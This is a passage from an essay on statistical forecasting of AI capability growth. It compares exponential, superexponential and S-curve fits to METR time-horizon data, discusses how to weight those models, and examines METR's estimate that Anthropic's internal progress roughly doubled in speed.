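The weights affect the chance of an early date more than they affect the mean date. In a mixture of the linear and quadratic curves, raising the quadratic's weight from 0.05 to 0.45 moves the mean date for a 125-year horizon from mid-2032 to mid-2031. The same change raises the chance of reaching that horizon by the end of 2029 from about 3% to about 25%, because there is almost no chance of that under the linear curve.

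Moss compared the fits using the leave-one-out log scores on which stacking is based. The totals differ by at most about 6 points. If a forecaster converted that difference directly into weights, as BMA does with log marginal likelihoods, the odds between the best and worst curves would be e⁶, or about 400 to 1, and the worst would get a weight of 0.0025.

Moss still calls the fits equal, and the standard errors published with the scores show why. Each total is a sum over many results, some of which fit one curve better and some its rival. Suppose there are 3,000 results, and the difference in log score between two curves averages 0.002 per result with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total difference is then 6, with a standard error of 0.1 × √3,000, or about 5.5, so another set of similar tasks could easily reverse the order. BMA doesn't account for this uncertainty, which is how the rival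 models of the US economy could each get a probability near 1 in different resamples when Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data.

The test is also weak for this purpose. When Moss's method withholds one result, it keeps the same AI system's results on other tasks. Those already show roughly how able the system is, so the curve over time adds little to the prediction. A test of forecasting has to withhold all results from the later systems.

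Moss's power law could have come out subexponential, but the fit to the data was superexponential. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, and the data barely moved the estimate of that date from its prior. A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that the linear curve and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older systems, the curves' scores were still close together, but the record had a visible kink that no smooth curve fit well.

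### Predicting the later part of the record

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight curves by expanding-window cross-validation. It fits the curves to the early part of a record, scores their predictions of everything that came later, then adds one more observation to the early part and repeats. The main criterion is the typical error over the following six months. The paper applies this test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of programming problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

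On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all the others. The reasoning line starts with a jump and then rises two to three times as fast as the other line. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, though that record contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

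A straight line on these scales means exponential growth of the time horizon. The winning description therefore has two periods of exponential growth at different rates, without doubling times that keep getting shorter. Someone who raised the weight on superexponential growth because progress had sped up was treating the speed-up as ongoing, but in this description it happens once and growth then continues at a steady exponential rate.

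Epoch AI could not separate these readings. Several curves that keep accelerating predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, and leaving out one observation could change the ranking. On three of the four measures, the test does count fairly strongly against a single exponential since 2023, because the dates of the break also roughly agree. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration of the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration of the time horizon to October 2024.

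Six months is also a short time for judging curves that will forecast several years. The tests on the time horizon begin in January 2024, so they cover only about four six-month periods that don't overlap. Epoch AI also drew its two lines already knowing when reasoning models had arrived. A forecaster at the start of 2024 could not have known where to put the break between the lines, and forecasters today have the same problem with the next break.

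### A ceiling that came too soon

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025. The curve begins to flatten on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favors the S-curve. Ge and colleagues, who acknowledge that the two fits have different aims, measure errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Predicting twice GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes adds only 29 to the sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds 300. An S-curve fitted this way therefore has to pass close to the last few systems, and the six years of earlier growth barely affect it.

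The fit also implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its final height when it begins to flatten. The system o3 came out in April 2025 with a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5 came out in August with a horizon of 138 minutes. A curve that begins to flatten in June, between those two releases, should level off at roughly three to four and a half hours.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. METR had changed its tasks by then. On the new tasks, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes, which would put the ceiling of the curve with a mid-2025 bend at four to seven hours. That curve is very probably wrong, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is well above this ceiling too, although its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

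Its failure is weaker evidence against levelling off in general. Ge and colleagues used the curve to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a forecast of its own, and wrote that data alone cannot rule out either view. Their fuller model multiplies two S-curves, one for a system's basic abilities and one for reasoning, which begin to flatten in November 2024 and June 2026. A product of staggered S-curves can look exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving. Anyone who gives weight to a plateau in this sense has to estimate how soon the next technology will arrive, which a chart of time horizons doesn't show.

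The horizon's growth might also slow because growth in computing power slows. Whitfill and colleagues assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the horizon depends on training computation and algorithms, and that algorithmic progress also depends on computation. They conclude that the horizon's growth rate should be proportional to that of computation, so if computation grew at half the rate, a doubling time of four months would become eight.

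Computation and the horizon both grew at fairly steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so past data can't show what happens when growth in computation slows. The Challenger forecast had the same problem with temperature. Moss's four curves can't account for such a slowdown either, because they predict average ability from the date alone.

### Several exponentials

A forecaster who puts all the weight on exponential growth still has to choose a rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. The table projects each rate forward from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, counting a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000.

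| Doubling time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | February 2028 | October 2033 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | Spring 2031 |
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2029 |

The exponential with an 89-day doubling time reaches 125 years slightly before the mean date for Moss's quadratic. Two forecasters who both assume exponential growth, but start their trend lines in 2023 and 2024, get dates more than a year and a half apart, compared with two and a half years between Moss's linear and quadratic curves. People debating the weight on "superexponential" growth can therefore overlook the choice of start year within the exponential model, which matters nearly as much.

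The rate also depends on which tasks are used. METR's older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts, averages over only a few people, and tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times have a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

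Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimate the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, and it predicts withheld results better than METR's assumption does. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

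Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, but their result changes how to interpret a change in the growth rate. By METR's figures, the time horizon of leading systems rose from 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to an hour in February 2025, doubling every 5.7 months, and then to over five hours by November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months. Much of the earlier growth was on the easy part of the scale, so underlying ability probably accelerated more than these doubling times suggest.

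The weights depend even more on the shape of the scale above eight hours. Lifland expects later doublings to be easier, which in Nguyen and Fithian's terms means the curve flattens again at long task lengths. Tasks of a month or more could test this directly, but METR's set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and people had been timed on 5 of them.

Benchmark tasks also may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant factor of 33 would delay an exponential forecast by only five doublings, or 22 months at 131 days each. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.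 Four months is too short to establish a trend, but if the gap keeps widening, the weights that suit benchmark tasks will be wrong for real research.

### Five per cent or forty-five

Forecasters with the same data disagree sharply about how much weight to give superexponential growth. One critic, Hilton, considers a weight above about 5% on a superexponential fit unreasonable. Lifland, who gave it 45% in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, agrees that the data provide little evidence and bases his weight on conceptual arguments.

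Moving the weight from 45% to 5% would require data that favour exponential growth by about 16 to 1, a difference of 2.7 in log marginal likelihood. That is less than half the largest gap between Moss's curves, and Moss treats even that gap as noise. So the fits can't establish which of the two weights is right. If the evidence is close to neutral, it barely changes the weights, so both are mostly priors.

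A fixed rule doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as an observation. Statisticians often approximate the penalty for one extra parameter by dividing a model's odds by √n, where n is the number of observations. Suppose the quadratic and linear curves fit equally well and start with equal weights. The quadratic then gets a weight of about 0.2 if the observations are 15 AI systems, but less than 0.02 if they are the 3,420 combinations of those systems with 228 tasks. The smaller count is easier to defend, since the dispute is about how ability changes from one system to the next, and running more tasks on the same systems adds little information about that. But the choice of count moves the answer from one side of Hilton's limit to the other.

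The disagreement is about how much an argument from outside the dataset can add to a curve's weight. Anyone who thinks a more complicated curve should get more weight only if it fits better will give it little weight at first and, with data like these, keep that weight low. Lifland thinks there are good reasons to expect the bend before looking at any fit, above all the argument that a superhuman coder would have an infinite time horizon. Earthquake experts do something similar when they give a model weight because of its physics, which is legitimate if the reasons apply to the forecast period.

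That condition reveals a second difference, which may explain part of the gap. A weight on a superexponential *fit* is most naturally read as the probability that growth is already superexponential and will continue along that curve. Lifland's argument about infinite horizons supports the weaker claim that growth will become superexponential at some point before the milestone. Someone could consistently give 5% to the first claim and 50% to the second. Lifland's revised schedule of May 2025 gave a 25% chance that growth was superexponential from the start, which is much closer to Hilton's limit than 45% is.

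New measurements of the horizon would take a while to settle even the narrower question. If the doubling time is now 4.3 months, a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last would be about half a doubling ahead of steady growth after 15 months. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings for a single system. The lead would take about 22 months to reach twice that error, and by then the horizon would have doubled seven times on the faster curve. Some forecasts put the arrival of the automated coder within those 22 months.

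### Growth inside Anthropic

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts in November 2026 because of an assessment by METR, whose staff had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The data included scores for unreleased models on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged the factor to be about 2.

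The range across analyses is wider than the 95% interval, which assumes that one analysis is correct. Draper likewise found a wider range across analyses of the Challenger's O-rings than a single curve gave. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff also had some disagreements among themselves.

A rough calculation shows how much this could change a weight. It assumes that points on the index track doublings of the time horizon, and it uses a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The midpoints of METR's two periods are about 16 months apart, or 3.7 doublings at 4.3 months each. This curve therefore predicts growth about 1.5 times as fast in the later period, while a steady exponential predicts no change. The table shows how strongly METR's result favours the superexponential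 curve if the error is normal on a logarithmic scale.

| How uncertain the estimate is | Odds for superexponential over steady growth | A weight of 5% becomes | A weight of 45% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | About 1,000 to 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| As in METR's judgment, with 1.3 and 3 about one standard deviation away | About 3 to 1 | 14% | 71% |

Using METR's judgment is equivalent to raising the likelihood ratio to a power of about 0.16. This discounts the ratio heavily, but the variation across analyses is a reason to do so. If steady growth were the only alternative, Hilton's limit of 5% would be hard to maintain under either row.

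A one-off increase in the growth rate also explains the result. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while progress in Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, with roughly linear progress on the ECI before and after, and the frontier as a whole has not doubled its pace twice.

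Other readers looked for a jump in level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model with no change in the rate of progress, but thinks the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast, and found that this matches METR's graph quite well. Both descriptions came after the data, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than predictions would be, but they show that we can't tell from the graph whether the acceleration is continuing or has finished.

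METR's evidence about causes is more useful than the shape of the graph. Its staff guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though they thought other factors had played a part in late 2025. If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, that is a reason to expect doubling times to keep getting shorter. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But nostalgebraist's explanation competes directly with the 80% guess.

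The findings affect the curves differently.

The model that assumes steady growth at the long-run rate should lose most of its weight in forecasts for the leading companies. Even before METR looked inside Anthropic, that model had done badly in Epoch AI's test, and three separate measures had shown a speed-up.

Exponential growth at a new, faster rate should get more weight. If growth in the time horizon sped up by the same factor of 1.9, the doubling time would fall from 89 days to 47, and a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach 125 years in December 2027. With a factor of 1.1, it would get there in April 2029. Forecasts of very early dates no longer need to put any weight on superexponential growth, so the argument between Hilton and Lifland matters less than it did in 2025.

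The weight on superexponential growth also rises, by an amount that depends mostly on how much of the acceleration came from AI. The AI Futures Project's model already has a separate term for AI speeding up AI research, so raising the weight on a superexponential trend for the same reason would count the acceleration twice.

A plateau looks less likely in the near term. In Ge and colleagues' fuller model, reasoning begins to flatten in June 2026, but Anthropic's scores through October show no slowdown. The height of any eventual ceiling is as uncertain as before. METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. That is hard to reconcile with the rate of AI progress being strictly proportional to the growth rate of computation. But it does not show that progress would continue if growth in computation slowed, because that growth has not slowed.

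All of this evidence concerns one company and well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. Benchmarks made up of such tasks are also running out of difficult questions. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which bear more directly on the choice of curve than the published scores do. Outside forecasters can't calculate a Bayes factor from evidence they haven't seen, so they have to decide how much to trust METR's judgment of it.
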